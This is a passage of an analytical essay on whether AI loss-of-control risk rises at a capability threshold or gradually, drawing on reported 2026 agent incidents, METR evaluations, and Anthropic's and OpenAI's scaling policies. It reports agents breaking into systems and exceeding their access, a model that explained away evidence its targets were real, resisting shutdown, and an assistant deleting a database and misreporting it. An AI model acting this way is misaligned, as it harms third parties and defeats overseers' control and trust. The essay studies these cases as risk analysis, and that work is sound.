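Several of the October cases occurred in regular use of agents rather than in artificial tests, according to Eurasia Review. Mythos 5 took data directly from a government map server while trying to work out where a photograph was taken. In another task, it avoided a fee that visitors to a state agency's website were supposed to pay. At OpenAI, one of the earliest signs of trouble in May came from an agent filling in a spreadsheet. It couldn't open the linked files, so it tried to break into an internal service to reach them. Weak safeguards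 seem to explain why the consequences were more serious in some cases than in others.

Treating access as separate from capability is a problem, however. Anthropic's models used access that people had left open. OpenAI had closed off access, but its agents gained it by finding a flaw that nobody knew about. *L*(*h*, *c*), introduced earlier, describes the chance of losing control as the horizon *h* grows in a fixed deployment context *c*. But an agent that is good enough at finding flaws can change *c* for itself, so if two models start with identical permissions, the stronger one might end up with more.

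This is probably the most important lesson of the Hugging Face attack for the dispute. It weakens the argument that a company can offset any increase in capability by restricting access, because restrictions hold only against agents that can't get round them. It doesn't follow that the risk jumps at some horizon, because models get better at finding flaws gradually, and defenders can repair each flaw the models reveal.

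### The same access, different behaviour

Propensity mattered as well. The three models in Anthropic's July report behaved differently when they met signs that their targets were real. Opus 4.7 recognised this in all four of its runs and carried on. Mythos 5 considered the possibility, then concluded again that it was in a simulation. The newest of the three, an internal research model, stopped. Anthropic warned against drawing strong conclusions from so few cases, which involved different tasks, but they do show that a newer model does not always go furthest.

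In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, the effort to make models behave as intended. By the end of August it had changed its view, and its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the incidents to weak operational security and two alignment problems: motivated reasoning, in which a model explains away evidence that its targets are real, and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

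Anthropic then ran an experiment that comes closer to isolating propensity. It deliberately trained a large model on 80 environments in which cheating could earn a reward. In simulations based partly on the summer's incidents, the resulting model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other organisations' systems. The same model before this training did not misbehave to the same degree, nor did several of Anthropic's public models.

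The training might also have improved some of the model's skills, but it seems to have mainly changed what the model would try to do. Two models with nearly the same time horizon could therefore carry very different risks in the same deployment, and a policy based only on capability would not distinguish between them.

### Whether any agent outlived its shutdown

The threshold view predicts agents that people can't switch off, but nobody has reported one. Anthropic found that none of its models had copied itself out or deliberately tried to escape. By 23 July OpenAI had shut down all known work on the family of models behind the Hugging Face attack. On 29 July it found one more version running at low volume and shut that down too, so even a model's owner can evidently lose track of a copy for several days.

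On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model in a separate test used material that earlier agents had left behind to regain administrator access to an internal service. Responders then removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created. The later agents could therefore benefit from the earlier agents' work after those agents had stopped running. But OpenAI had started both groups, and neither could have continued without the company.

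In one of the incidents, an agent also tried to acquire resources. Mythos 5 needed an email account to publish its malicious software, and it needed a phone number to open the account. It tried several ways of getting money for a phone number, but all of them failed. It then found a free email provider that would accept it, and it completed the attack. Its failure to get money fits RepliBench's finding that models had trouble with the financial side of operating independently, although that test used much weaker models.

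So nobody has observed the change in kind that the threshold view predicts. It is less clear how much this counts against the view, because people shut down active agents in only a few of these incidents, and those agents were running on machines the people controlled. Most of Anthropic's runs had finished months before anyone looked at them.

The agents were also trying to pass tests, which gave them little reason to keep running afterwards. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, calls talk of agents "going rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism. Anthropic similarly saw no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own. The objection is reasonable, but an agent could become hard to stop without such a goal. For example, an agent given an impossible task and a fixed time limit could stay active past the limit to try to finish.

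An agent may also have stayed hidden, since people can list only the incidents that somebody found. This is more plausible for a few dormant copies than for a growing population, which would need more and more computing power. Whoever was paying for that power would eventually notice.

### Why the incidents give no rate

Two published rates of agent misbehaviour measure different things, and neither is a good guide to ordinary use. Anthropic's July review found intrusions into real organisations in six of the 141,006 runs in which a model could have reached the internet, or about one in 23,500. AISI counted any unsanctioned action on the internet, and found them in 10 of 122 runs where it had switched internet access on. That is 8%, nearly 2,000 times Anthropic's rate.

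It is unclear even what to count. The Hugging Face attack can be counted as one incident, as about 700 agents, or as 17,613 recorded actions, which is Dubach's total from Hugging Face's report. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that Anthropic's four break-ins, including the one from January, all came from tests built by the same outside partner. They may be closer to one mistake with several consequences than to four separate pieces of evidence.

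The number of known cases also depends on how thoroughly people search for them. Anthropic began its review only because OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack, and its first search missed the January case. It then widened the search to 481 million transcripts and found no further cases like these four, according to Infosecurity Magazine. In late September it found the milder cases it disclosed in October.

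Companies also choose which incidents to disclose. Ynetnews' *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident* cites a Reuters report that OpenAI agents had hijacked a German-language wiki and other sites, which OpenAI chose not to disclose until Reuters made it public. In October the US government began requiring companies to notify affected parties, so more cases will probably become known even if agents behave no worse.

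The number of agents at work has been growing too. If companies ran twice as many and each was half as likely to cause an incident, the total would stay the same. A cluster of reports in one summer could therefore appear whether the risk from each run rose smoothly, rose suddenly, or even fell.

A better test would run successive generations of models through the same sealed copy of one environment, with the same permissions and the same definition of a violation. This would show whether overstepping rises, falls or suddenly changes from one generation to the next. Anthropic has started rerunning its models in altered versions of the environments where the break-ins happened, to find out why the models behaved as they did.

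## Expert judgement: where people have placed the line

Testing successive models in the same environment might reveal a sudden change in behaviour, but it would take several generations of models. People who want to draw a line now have to rely on judgement. Some have named a level of ability at which they expect the danger to grow sharply. Others instead grade losses of control by severity.

### METR's 20 hours

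METR's evaluations of OpenAI's models come closest to setting a numerical threshold for self-sustaining agents. In November 2025 METR assessed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a successor to GPT-5, for two abilities that it considers precursors of an AI takeover. One is "rogue replication", METR's name for agents that sustain themselves and evade shutdown. The other is speeding up AI researchers more than tenfold compared with working without AI. METR thought the risk of takeover was probably low if agents could do neither, though it acknowledged other routes, such as sabotage inside an AI company.

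The model's horizon was only 2 hours 42 minutes, but METR was more interested in what OpenAI might build over the next six months. It simulated many continuations of the trend and took as its worst case a value that only one in 40 exceeded, which was 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR believed that most other projection methods would give less than 20 hours, and that even a 20-hour model would fall short of what either precursor required.

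METR named a level it considered safe but did not say where danger would begin. A survey of AI risks by Grey and Segerie cites METR for an estimate that autonomous replication needs a time horizon of "weeks". Two working weeks are 80 hours, which is two doublings above 20 hours, or eight months of progress at the recent pace.

METR based its reasoning on the gap between tests and ordinary life. Agents that could solve many hour-long programming problems still made catastrophic errors when stocking a vending machine or organising a simple party. Agents trying to survive on their own would also face opponents, such as fraud-prevention teams and the police. METR expected that they would need to be much more reliable, at much more complex operations, than its tasks required.

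The time horizon depends heavily on the success rate chosen. METR estimates that a model with a 20-hour horizon at 50% success would have a horizon of only about five hours at 80%. Suppose that an agent in hiding can tolerate only one failure in a hundred. If its 50% horizon is 80 hours, METR's curve gives a 99% horizon of about 50 minutes, and a constant hazard rate gives about 70 minutes. Both figures extrapolate well beyond the evidence, but they suggest why someone might accept that an agent has a 50% horizon of weeks and still doubt that it would last long among people looking for it.

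The 20-hour judgement warrants caution, partly because METR's tasks at the time could not have measured such a horizon. When METR combined the best result any agent had achieved on each task, the hypothetical composite agent had a horizon of only about 10 hours, and METR considered even that figure biased upwards. The judgement also depended on assurances from OpenAI that METR did not verify, an arrangement METR had introduced with its GPT-5 evaluation. Some of the information behind the 20-hour assumption was confidential, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the report.

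Progress used up much of the margin quickly. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, had a measured horizon of at least 16 hours. METR's worst-case projection for OpenAI's models that month had been 13 hours 25 minutes. A reader in late 2026 can therefore no longer take much comfort from a judgement about 20-hour models. The result doesn't refute the projection, because the model came from another company and METR had changed its tasks.

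### Lines drawn at automated research

More people have proposed lines for AI research than for self-sustaining agents. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) suggests that AI research might start to speed up substantially once horizons reach one month, or roughly 170 hours of work. The author was hesitant about this suggestion and about extrapolating the trend that far.

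Two other proposals base the line on what an AI company would rather give up instead of on horizons. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) reports the conclusions of a two-day workshop, where 20 participants from several countries agreed on two thresholds. A company crosses the first, at which agents "automate most internal research and engineering", when losing the agents would reduce its productivity more than laying off half its software engineers and researchers.

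This is less demanding than it sounds. Suppose a company's staff produce 100 units of work a week without AI, and output is proportional to the number of staff. If agents triple everyone's output, the company produces 300 units. Output would fall to 100 without the agents and to 150 with half the staff, so losing the agents would be worse. If agents raise output by only half, to 150 units, it would fall to 100 without the agents and to 75 with half the staff, so losing half the staff would be worse. The two losses are equal when agents double output.

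If Anthropic's engineers were right about their fourfold speed-up and its researchers had the same gain, the company would already be past the first threshold, even though people still direct most of its work. The doubling at the top of METR's survey would put a company exactly at that threshold. The workshop's definition therefore seems to mark an earlier stage than its name suggests.

The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) uses a similar test with a very different result. Its "automated coder" arrives when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. AI that only makes engineers faster can't meet this condition, however large the speedup, because the agents have to be able to do the work without them.

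METR's tenfold speed-up lies between these two tests but is closer to full automation. If checking and correcting an agent's code takes a tenth of the time a person would need to write it, the speed-up can't exceed ten, even if the agent writes instantly. METR thought that thorough checking would take longer than that in at least some areas, so agents would have to work with very little oversight to reach a tenfold speed-up.

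A company could move gradually from using agents that double people's output to using agents that replace them, even though this might look like a change in kind. Engineers might first stop writing code, then stop reading most of it, and finally find that the agents rarely needed their help. At some point along the way the company would prefer the agents to its engineers, but the agents' abilities need not jump at that point.

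In early 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the AI Futures forecasters, moved his median date for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. That date would correspond to a horizon of about 1,500 hours, or nine months of full-time work, if horizons doubled every four months from the 12 hours of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. This conversion is rough, since progress may speed up or slow down before then.

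AI Futures changed its date partly because it had switched to METR's enlarged set of tasks. This raised GPT-5's measured horizon by more than half, though the model itself hadn't changed. That increase is equivalent to less than three months of progress, so it can't alone explain a shift of about a year and a half. The group also added results for newer models. The Redwood forecaster had moved the other way after GPT-5's release in 2025, lowering the estimated chance of fully automated AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%. Experts evidently change their dates a good deal in response to the latest models.

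### Research agents that escape

The workshop's second threshold connects automated research to self-sustaining agents. Agents cross it when they can improve themselves or other systems to a catastrophic level within about a year, with little computing power and help from at most a handful of people with generic technical skills. "Catastrophic" means able to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. Clymer and colleagues thought agents might never cross this threshold.

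Their definition of "little computing power" is puzzling because it includes anything below 100 times what leading developers use for training. They may have meant a hundredth. The difference matters for escaped agents, which might conceivably steal or rent a hundredth of a leading company's computing power but could hardly get 100 times what the company has without anyone noticing.

If the smaller figure is right, agents past the second threshold could improve themselves cheaply and might not fall behind the models companies were building, which would undermine one reason for calm about escapes. Clymer and colleagues compare such agents to time bombs because they become extremely dangerous only after months or years. On this account, an escape that looked minor at first could still be the decisive event.

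The workshop used both thresholds as deadlines for preparation, since most of the safety practices it had in mind would take over two years to put in place. It called the thresholds "communication tools, not triggers for action" and did not treat either as the point where danger starts. It also recommended strengthening safeguards step by step as companies automated more of their research. Someone who believes risk rises smoothly could accept all of this.

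### Grading the damage or the warning signs

Stix and colleagues distinguish deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control by how much damage an event does. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios in which people lose control of AI, but only 12 were concrete enough to estimate their cost. Deviation ends at $1.4 billion, a figure that comes from a 2011 US government assessment, which counted a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least $1 billion. Strict loss of control begins at existential catastrophe. Eight of the 12 scenarios are bounded loss of control and four are strict.

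The scheme can in principle distinguish a severe event from a persistent one, but Stix and colleagues used the same dollar estimate for both because the scenarios contained too little detail about persistence. Their chart therefore has no place for an agent that does little damage but that nobody can remove. This is a serious gap for the present question, because the threshold view and a damage scale would disagree most about such agents.

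Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, take their method from military intelligence, where analysts decide in advance which signs would point to an attack and then watch for them. Writing for the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, they list seven signs for AI:

- scheming, or secretly pursuing goals that its operators did not intend
- manipulating people
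- deceiving people
- resisting shutdown or correction
- acquiring resources without permission
- pursuing a wrong goal that happened to work in training
- drifting away from intended behaviour over time

IST's warning levels run from 0 to 5. At Level 1, warning signs appear only in research. For example, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown script in 79 of 100 controlled experiments by the research group Palisade. Clearer instructions reduced such behaviour but didn't eliminate it in every model. Level 2 includes isolated incidents in real use, and Level 3 requires consistent patterns across several deployments. Level 4 involves widespread incidents, strategic concealment, measurable harm, or at least three signs in a single case. At Level 5, controls have failed, corrections don't work, and large-scale harm is occurring.

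The two schemes can grade the same incident very differently. In 2025 an AI coding assistant deleted a company's live database, despite instructions to change nothing. It then created more than 4,000 fake user records and falsely claimed that the deletion was irreversible. Stix and colleagues consider this a deviation, their lowest grade, because the damage was small and easy to contain. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues find three of their signs in it, along with concealment and harm. That might be enough for Level 4, their second highest, if a single case can qualify, but not if incidents must also be widespread. Their description permits either reading, and they take no position on today's level.

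The disagreement arises because Stix and colleagues grade the harm an event has done, whereas the IST levels are meant to warn of harm to come. A scale based on damage will register a fast-growing danger late. A scale based on warning signs can register it early, but may also lead to false alarms over an agent that was covering up a mistake and had no prospect of escaping anyone's control.

### Whether the highest grade is a threshold

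Both schemes draw a line near the top, based on whether people can recover. After a strict loss of control, nothing people did could repair the damage. The IST scheme's line is the point beyond which people can't return systems to a safe state without destructive measures. This condition is less severe, since wiping thousands of servers would be destructive but might well restore safety.

Neither scheme ties the line to a level of capability, though a defender of the threshold view could reasonably say that people who grade the risk have ended up accepting a change in kind. Stix and colleagues argue that researchers don't yet agree on which capabilities could cause a loss of control, which skills make them up, or how much of each would be enough. They add that several capabilities might be dangerous in combination even if each was below its own threshold. For instance, an agent that was mediocre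 at both hacking and persuasion might still get into a system by using one where the other failed.

People might also pass the point of no return without noticing. Stix and colleagues call loss of control a potentially "creeping problem", because it may be hard to say when control was lost. The IST working group likewise thought models might gradually gain influence over social and economic decisions. There would then still be a sharp line between recoverable and unrecoverable outcomes, even though nothing sudden had happened.

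Stix and colleagues describe a "state of vulnerability" in which a single malfunction could set off a loss of control. This is closer to a threshold that people could use. They speculate that most paths from there eventually end in a loss of control, since people are unlikely to rule out every malfunction. They base this on a theoretical map of possible futures, without assigning probabilities. If the chance of failure each year were small enough, society could remain vulnerable for a very long time without a disaster.

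### How near current systems are

The International AI Safety Report 2026, written with guidance from more than 100 independent experts, judged that existing systems had the beginnings of some of the relevant abilities but were not yet capable enough for people to lose control of them. According to The Korea Times, it called the likelihood, nature and timing of the risk "unusually ambiguous". The report appeared in February, before Mythos Preview and the summer's break-ins, so it doesn't show what the same experts would think of later models.

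In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave a much more urgent warning. According to the Korea Times, he thought a swarm of agents could seize control of the internet within six to twelve months if companies did not put more work into safeguards. The two judgements are compatible, because the report assessed existing systems and Amodei was talking about future ones. The risk he described depends on how many agents there are and how good the defences are, as well as on what each agent can do.

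If horizons kept doubling every four months from Mythos Preview's 16 hours in April 2026, they would be about 110 to 300 hours in the period Amodei named, or roughly three to eight working weeks. That fits the estimate that replication needs a horizon of weeks, but the match may be a coincidence, and taking over the internet would be far harder than keeping a few copies running. Amodei presumably knows more about unreleased models than outside experts do, so his forecast deserves attention. But he also runs a company with a stake in how governments respond, so his forecast can't replace evidence that others can check.

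### How far apart the proposals are

The proposals mark different events, and only some of them imply a horizon.

| Source | What would change | Where the line is | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Agents could sustain themselves or speed up research tenfold | Somewhere above 20 hours | Test results and experience with earlier agents |
| Grey and Segerie, citing METR | Agents could replicate autonomously | Weeks | METR's estimate |
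| Redwood Research | AI research might speed up substantially | One month | A forecaster's judgement |
| Clymer and colleagues, first threshold | Losing the agents would cost more than losing half the staff | About a twofold speed-up | Agreement at a workshop |
| AI Futures | A company would give up all its software engineers first | About nine months, inferred from the forecast date | A forecast that uses METR's data |
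| Stix and colleagues, strict loss of control | Humanity could not recover | Existential catastrophe | Published scenarios |
| Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, Level 5 | Controls and corrections would fail | Large-scale harm | Expert discussions and past incidents |

The horizons run from 20 hours to about 1,500, a 75-fold range. If agents' horizons double every four months, they would cross that range in about two years, so people who disagree about the level may disagree much less about how soon to prepare. If doubling takes seven months, as it did on average from 2019, the range would take more than three and a half years to cross.

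None of the horizons is tied to a specific number of copies or strength of defence. METR considered hostile surroundings only in general terms. In the earlier illustration, doubling the speed at which defenders shut agents down moved the critical horizon from 25 hours to 200, which is more than the difference between METR's safe level and a horizon of several weeks. A proposal of "weeks" or "a month" is therefore incomplete without specifying where the agents would be running and who would be trying to stop them.

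Measurements can help predict when agents will reach a given horizon, but the claim that a particular horizon is dangerous still rests on judgement. METR had the most experience to draw on, but only with agents that could not sustain themselves. The judgements are also less independent than they appear. AI Futures bases its forecasts on METR's horizons, Clymer and colleagues used them to argue that automated research could be near, and Grey and Segerie took their replication level from METR. If METR's tasks overstate how quickly agents are improving at real work, most of these forecasts will be too early for the same reason.

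## Case record: what happened when companies tied duties to capability lines

AI companies wrote rules long before anyone could check these judgements. By 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had models close enough to some of their capability thresholds to test the promises attached to those thresholds. Most of the evidence comes from thresholds for biological weapons and hacking, because neither company has a threshold in force for self-sustaining agents.

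### How an if-then commitment works

In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, Karnofsky explains the scheme with the example of a model that could talk a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction. The company makes this ability its tripwire. If a model has it, determined users must reliably fail to get the advice, and terrorists must be highly unlikely to obtain the model's weights. A company that can't meet these conditions should not deploy or even store the model until it can. In practice, it would probably have to pause development when warning signs appeared.

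People who disagree about how soon the danger will arrive can accept the same commitment. Someone who expects the ability soon thinks the company will have to build real safeguards, while someone who doubts it will ever arrive expects the company to do little more than run some tests.

Evaluators usually can't test for the tripwire itself, since they can't ask volunteers to build and release a weapon. They use substitutes, such as harmless laboratory work or, most often, questions about chemistry and biology. These substitutes are easier than the real task, so a failure is more informative than a pass, as with replication tests. Karnofsky therefore suggests leaving a margin, so that the company acts when tests show a model getting near the tripwire. The margin should also cover the time it takes to build safeguards. If building them takes a year, and time horizons double every four months,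 the company has to start when models reach an eighth of the horizon it is worried about.

METR's original proposal, which Karnofsky (2026) quotes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, also included an escape clause to account for competitors who made no such promises. A company could continue past its own capability line if it thought other developers were creating unacceptable risks and it had tried everything else to prevent them. But it would have to tell its staff, its board and the government that its work was no longer safe.

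### Anthropic's first autonomy threshold

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the safety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. ASL-3 required stricter protection than ASL-2, and autonomous replication and adaptation was one of the abilities that would trigger it.

This trigger lasted 13 months. Anthropic replaced it with a "checkpoint" in October 2024, according to the changelog in the company's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). When a model reaches the checkpoint, Anthropic tests it further and speeds up its preparations, but stricter safeguards don't follow automatically. Anthropic explained that it had wanted some threshold while it learned more about the threats, and that it no longer believed these abilities, at the level it had first considered,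 called for ASL-3.

The best-known threshold for autonomy began as a placeholder. This doesn't refute the threshold view, because Anthropic may have set its threshold well below the real one. Its benchmark was tasks that take an expert two to eight hours, and METR later judged that even models with a 20-hour horizon would fall short of self-sustaining operation.

The same revision removed a fixed safety margin, the 2023 policy's sixfold buffer in "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms). If effective compute grew ninefold a year, a rate Anthropic uses as an example, that buffer would last about ten months. But Anthropic found it could not confidently predict how much more capable a model would become with six times the effective compute. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges on its policy page that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the buffer.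 It considered the risk minimal because abilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale. Smooth improvement matters here because a margin gives little protection against an ability that jumps across it.

In March 2025 Anthropic also dropped its promise to define the tests for each safety level before it had models at the level below. Its reason was that capability thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels".

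### Strict safeguards without proof of danger

Anthropic activated ASL-3 in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good case that its model posed a low risk of helping people make biological or chemical weapons. It did so without having shown that the model crossed the threshold, which is how Karnofsky's margin is supposed to work.

The commitment seems to have changed what Anthropic did. To meet the standard, it developed classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous content. Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025, believes it would not have made its models so hard to misuse without something like the policy. Many departments with other priorities had to cooperate, and a public goal gave them a reason to. He is less sure that the result justified all the effort.

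Anthropic also made the security half of ASL-3 easier to meet that month. It excluded sophisticated insiders, such as skilled employees with access, from the attackers the standard had to stop. It argued that the danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that theft by a few employees would add little to that danger. That may be right, but a company can more easily keep a promise if it can change the requirement in the month it falls due. Karnofsky reports that staff had disagreed about whether ASL-3 covered such employees, and he considered it unrealistic to meet the stricter reading in the time available.

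Nine months later, even after a large randomised trial, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence to convince others that the risk was high. In its announcement of Version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) calls this a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could not argue strongly that they were safe, but passing such easy tests did not show that they were dangerous. Better studies took so long that stronger models were available by the time the studies ended. A nine-month study of self-sustaining agents would have the same problem, because horizons would grow almost fivefold during the study at the recent pace.

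Tests of automated research had similar problems. Another of Anthropic's thresholds was whether a model could fully automate the work of the company's entry-level researchers. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 could not, but said that ruling this out was becoming difficult and depended on more subjective assessments than it would like. It still published a report on the risk of sabotage, as it had promised to do for models clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

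### How Anthropic dropped the duty to wait

Two weeks after that decision, Anthropic replaced the whole policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) had described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 separated what Anthropic would do regardless of its competitors from what it thought the whole industry should do. It moved the strictest safeguards into the industry recommendations, and Anthropic no longer promised to wait until they were in place if competitors went ahead.

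Anthropic gave three reasons. Ambiguous tests made a weak public case for action, the political climate had turned against regulation, and no company could meet the highest requirements alone. For example, the research organisation RAND had said that the level of security needed to stop the most capable states from stealing a model was "currently not possible".

Two narrower duties to delay remain. Both apply to "highly capable" models, those that cross a threshold for automated AI research. If Anthropic has such a model or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This duty ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If every competitor at that level has strong safety measures, Anthropic will delay until its own measures match theirs. Many people worry most about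 a close race in which even one competitor lacks strong safety measures, and neither duty applies in that case.

### Why Karnofsky thinks a single line was a mistake

Karnofsky says he pushed for this change for about a year and takes significant responsibility for it. He now thinks it was wrong to imagine a single "risk line" that would come early enough to keep companies from imposing serious risks on everyone else, yet late enough for the evidence to persuade governments to act. He sees a potentially vast "grey zone" between these two points, in which a company can't show that its model is safe and can't convince the world that it is dangerous. He expects that if one company stopped there, most people would see it as crying wolf.

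His argument is about evidence and politics, and doesn't depend on how risk grows. *L*, the probability of losing control, could jump at some horizon and still leave a wide grey zone if nobody could find the jump in advance. It could also rise smoothly and leave almost no grey zone if people could measure it well. So Version 3.0 is poor evidence for the continuum view, although it reads like a retreat from thresholds.

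Karnofsky also says that under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to pause or slow down alone if it had declared that a model crossed one of the higher thresholds. He thought this could be "extremely damaging to the company" and would do the public little good, so he felt enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities or that safeguards were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls, but outsiders can't easily check this, particularly when the company itself calls the assessments subjective.

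The safeguards required at higher levels were another problem. ASL-3 was difficult but achievable, so people worked towards it. The next levels seemed to require protection against state-backed attackers within about two years, which Karnofsky thought impossible without a pause that might last for years. Staff could either try approaches that were unlikely to work or make gradual improvements and hope the deadline didn't come soon. Version 3.0 replaced these requirements with a published roadmap of goals that Anthropic considers ambitious but achievable, and regular reports on the risks of its models.

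Karnofsky works for Anthropic, which this change freed from an expensive promise, so his conclusion deserves some suspicion. His account of the pressure is more credible because it reflects badly on how Anthropic was assessing its models. He also made a testable prediction in February 2026, when he said he did not believe any leading company would slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like this.

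### The thresholds Anthropic has now

Version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026, has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one concerns AI systems in high-stakes settings, and one concerns automated research. None of them is about agents that sustain themselves outside human control.

The high-stakes threshold covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have a moderate capacity to act autonomously and conceal what they are doing. A system crosses the threshold when it could plausibly carry out sabotage that permanently and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe. Anthropic expects the threshold to apply first inside AI companies, where a model might interfere with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety.

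Anthropic calls this a "capability or usage threshold", so how a model is used also matters. Engineers might use a model to draft code that they check line by line, then let the same model change training runs by itself. That might put it over the line even though its time horizon is the same, and the company could reverse this by taking the access away. In the notation used earlier, whether a model crosses the line depends on both the horizon *h* and the deployment context *c*.

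The safeguards also increase by degrees. When sabotage is barely plausible, a developer can argue mainly that its models aren't capable enough. As the risk becomes harder to rule out, the developer needs some combination of restricted access, monitoring, and evidence that its models have no tendency to deceive. Most of this fits the continuum view. But "extensive" access and "moderate" capacity have no agreed measure, so two careful evaluators could place the same system on different sides of the line.

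Anthropic tried to be more exact about automated research. A model crosses that threshold if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. Anthropic also treats the threshold as crossed if AI progress is twice as fast as before, plausibly because of automation, and seems likely to accelerate further. Twice as fast means two years' progress in one, so if AI systems had been improving ninefold a year in effective compute, they would now improve 81-fold.

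Anthropic has revised this definition twice since February. In July it decided that a large contribution from AI doesn't cross the threshold unless overall progress speeds up. For instance, if research would have slowed to half its old pace without AI tools but held steady with them, AI would have doubled the pace without crossing the threshold. Anthropic wants to detect the start of dramatic self-improvement, which it admits "has proven difficult to operationalize".

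### Objections to the new policy

When TIME reported the change in February, Chris Painter of METR warned of "frog-boiling". He feared that without fixed thresholds, danger could rise gradually without ever causing alarm. If each new model raised the yearly chance of losing control by a fifth, ten models would raise it sixfold, though no single release would look much worse than the last. His objection doesn't depend on risk jumping at any point. A fixed line is useful here because a gradual rise in danger is hard to notice.

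Anthropic's risk reports are a partial answer. The company must publish one every three to six months and assess in absolute terms how much risk remains, so a reader could compare the latest report with the first. But no finding obliges Anthropic to stop. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy decide whether to continue. If their case for continuing relies heavily on competitors' models being dangerous anyway, they also need approval from the board and from a separate trust that helps oversee the company.

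Other critics, who had understood the policy as an unconditional commitment to pause, accused Anthropic of breaking a promise. Some said that people had chosen careers on that basis. Karnofsky accepts that the policy easily gave this impression and that Anthropic was responsible for it. He points out that the company had always reserved the right to revise the policy, including in response to competitors. But a promise is a weak constraint if its maker can withdraw it when it becomes burdensome, and the old policy could have stated more prominently that the pause depended on what others did.

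Karnofsky hopes that other companies will copy the new reports and roadmaps, and that public comparison will push everyone to improve. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that such a "race to the top" is worthwhile. He argues that even Anthropic's standards are "woefully inadequate", and that getting competitors to match those standards does not make up for also encouraging them to build powerful AI faster.

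### What happened when OpenAI reached its highest level

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, as updated in 2025, sets two thresholds for each danger the company tracks. High capability could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm, and Critical capability could create "unprecedented new pathways" to it. The Critical wording fits a change in kind. The framework requires sufficient safeguards before OpenAI deploys a model at High. At Critical, it also requires them during development, whether or not the company plans a release.

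OpenAI's thresholds cover biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI self-improvement. The company put long-range autonomy, autonomous replication and the undermining of safeguards in a separate group of research topics, for which it was still developing threat models and tests. Its framework therefore set no capability line for the ability central to the threshold view.

Critics noticed gaps in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework before anyone needed its highest level, Critical. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 forum post, noted that OpenAI had not yet specified how it would respond to Critical capabilities. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz objected that the framework applied only to specific, measurable threats that OpenAI had named in advance. The Hugging Face attack partly supports his objection. It involved hacking, which OpenAI tracked, but it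 grew because agents coordinated and got around restrictions, behaviors closer to the framework's research topics.

In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, no higher than High. On 7 August it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. Amelia Glaese, an OpenAI vice president, said people could not proceed with their work until it met the requirements, however long that took, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*.

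In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical level for hacking. OpenAI began a limited release two days later, less than four weeks after the pause. Axios reported that only a small group of testers could use the model's most powerful hacking abilities. Reaching the Critical level therefore changed how OpenAI secured Astra and who could use it, but didn't delay its release for long.

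OpenAI took only 25 days to go from being unable to rule out the Critical level to declaring that Astra had reached it, while Anthropic was still uncertain about biological weapons after nine months. Hacking is probably easier to test than biological weapons capability, because evaluators can build a realistic network and let a model attack it. For self-sustaining agents, probably only the technical parts, such as breaking into servers and copying files, could be tested as quickly.

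OpenAI decided that its framework needed replacing as models approached the thresholds in it. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) notes that most of the document dates from 2023. No finished replacement seems to have appeared by the end of November. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Anthropic had moved in a similar direction when it stopped listing exact safeguards for future models and asked developers for strong arguments instead.

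Google DeepMind's 2024 framework was more flexible from the start. It defined "critical capability levels" and used early-warning tests to detect models approaching them, but let the company choose safeguards case by case. If a model reached a warning level before the safeguards were ready, Google could pause deployment or development, or it could take other measures, such as running more precise tests, without pausing either.

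### What caused the pauses of 2026

Both companies held back work several times between August and November. The table groups these decisions by the cause the company or news reports gave.

| Date | Company | What it held back | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
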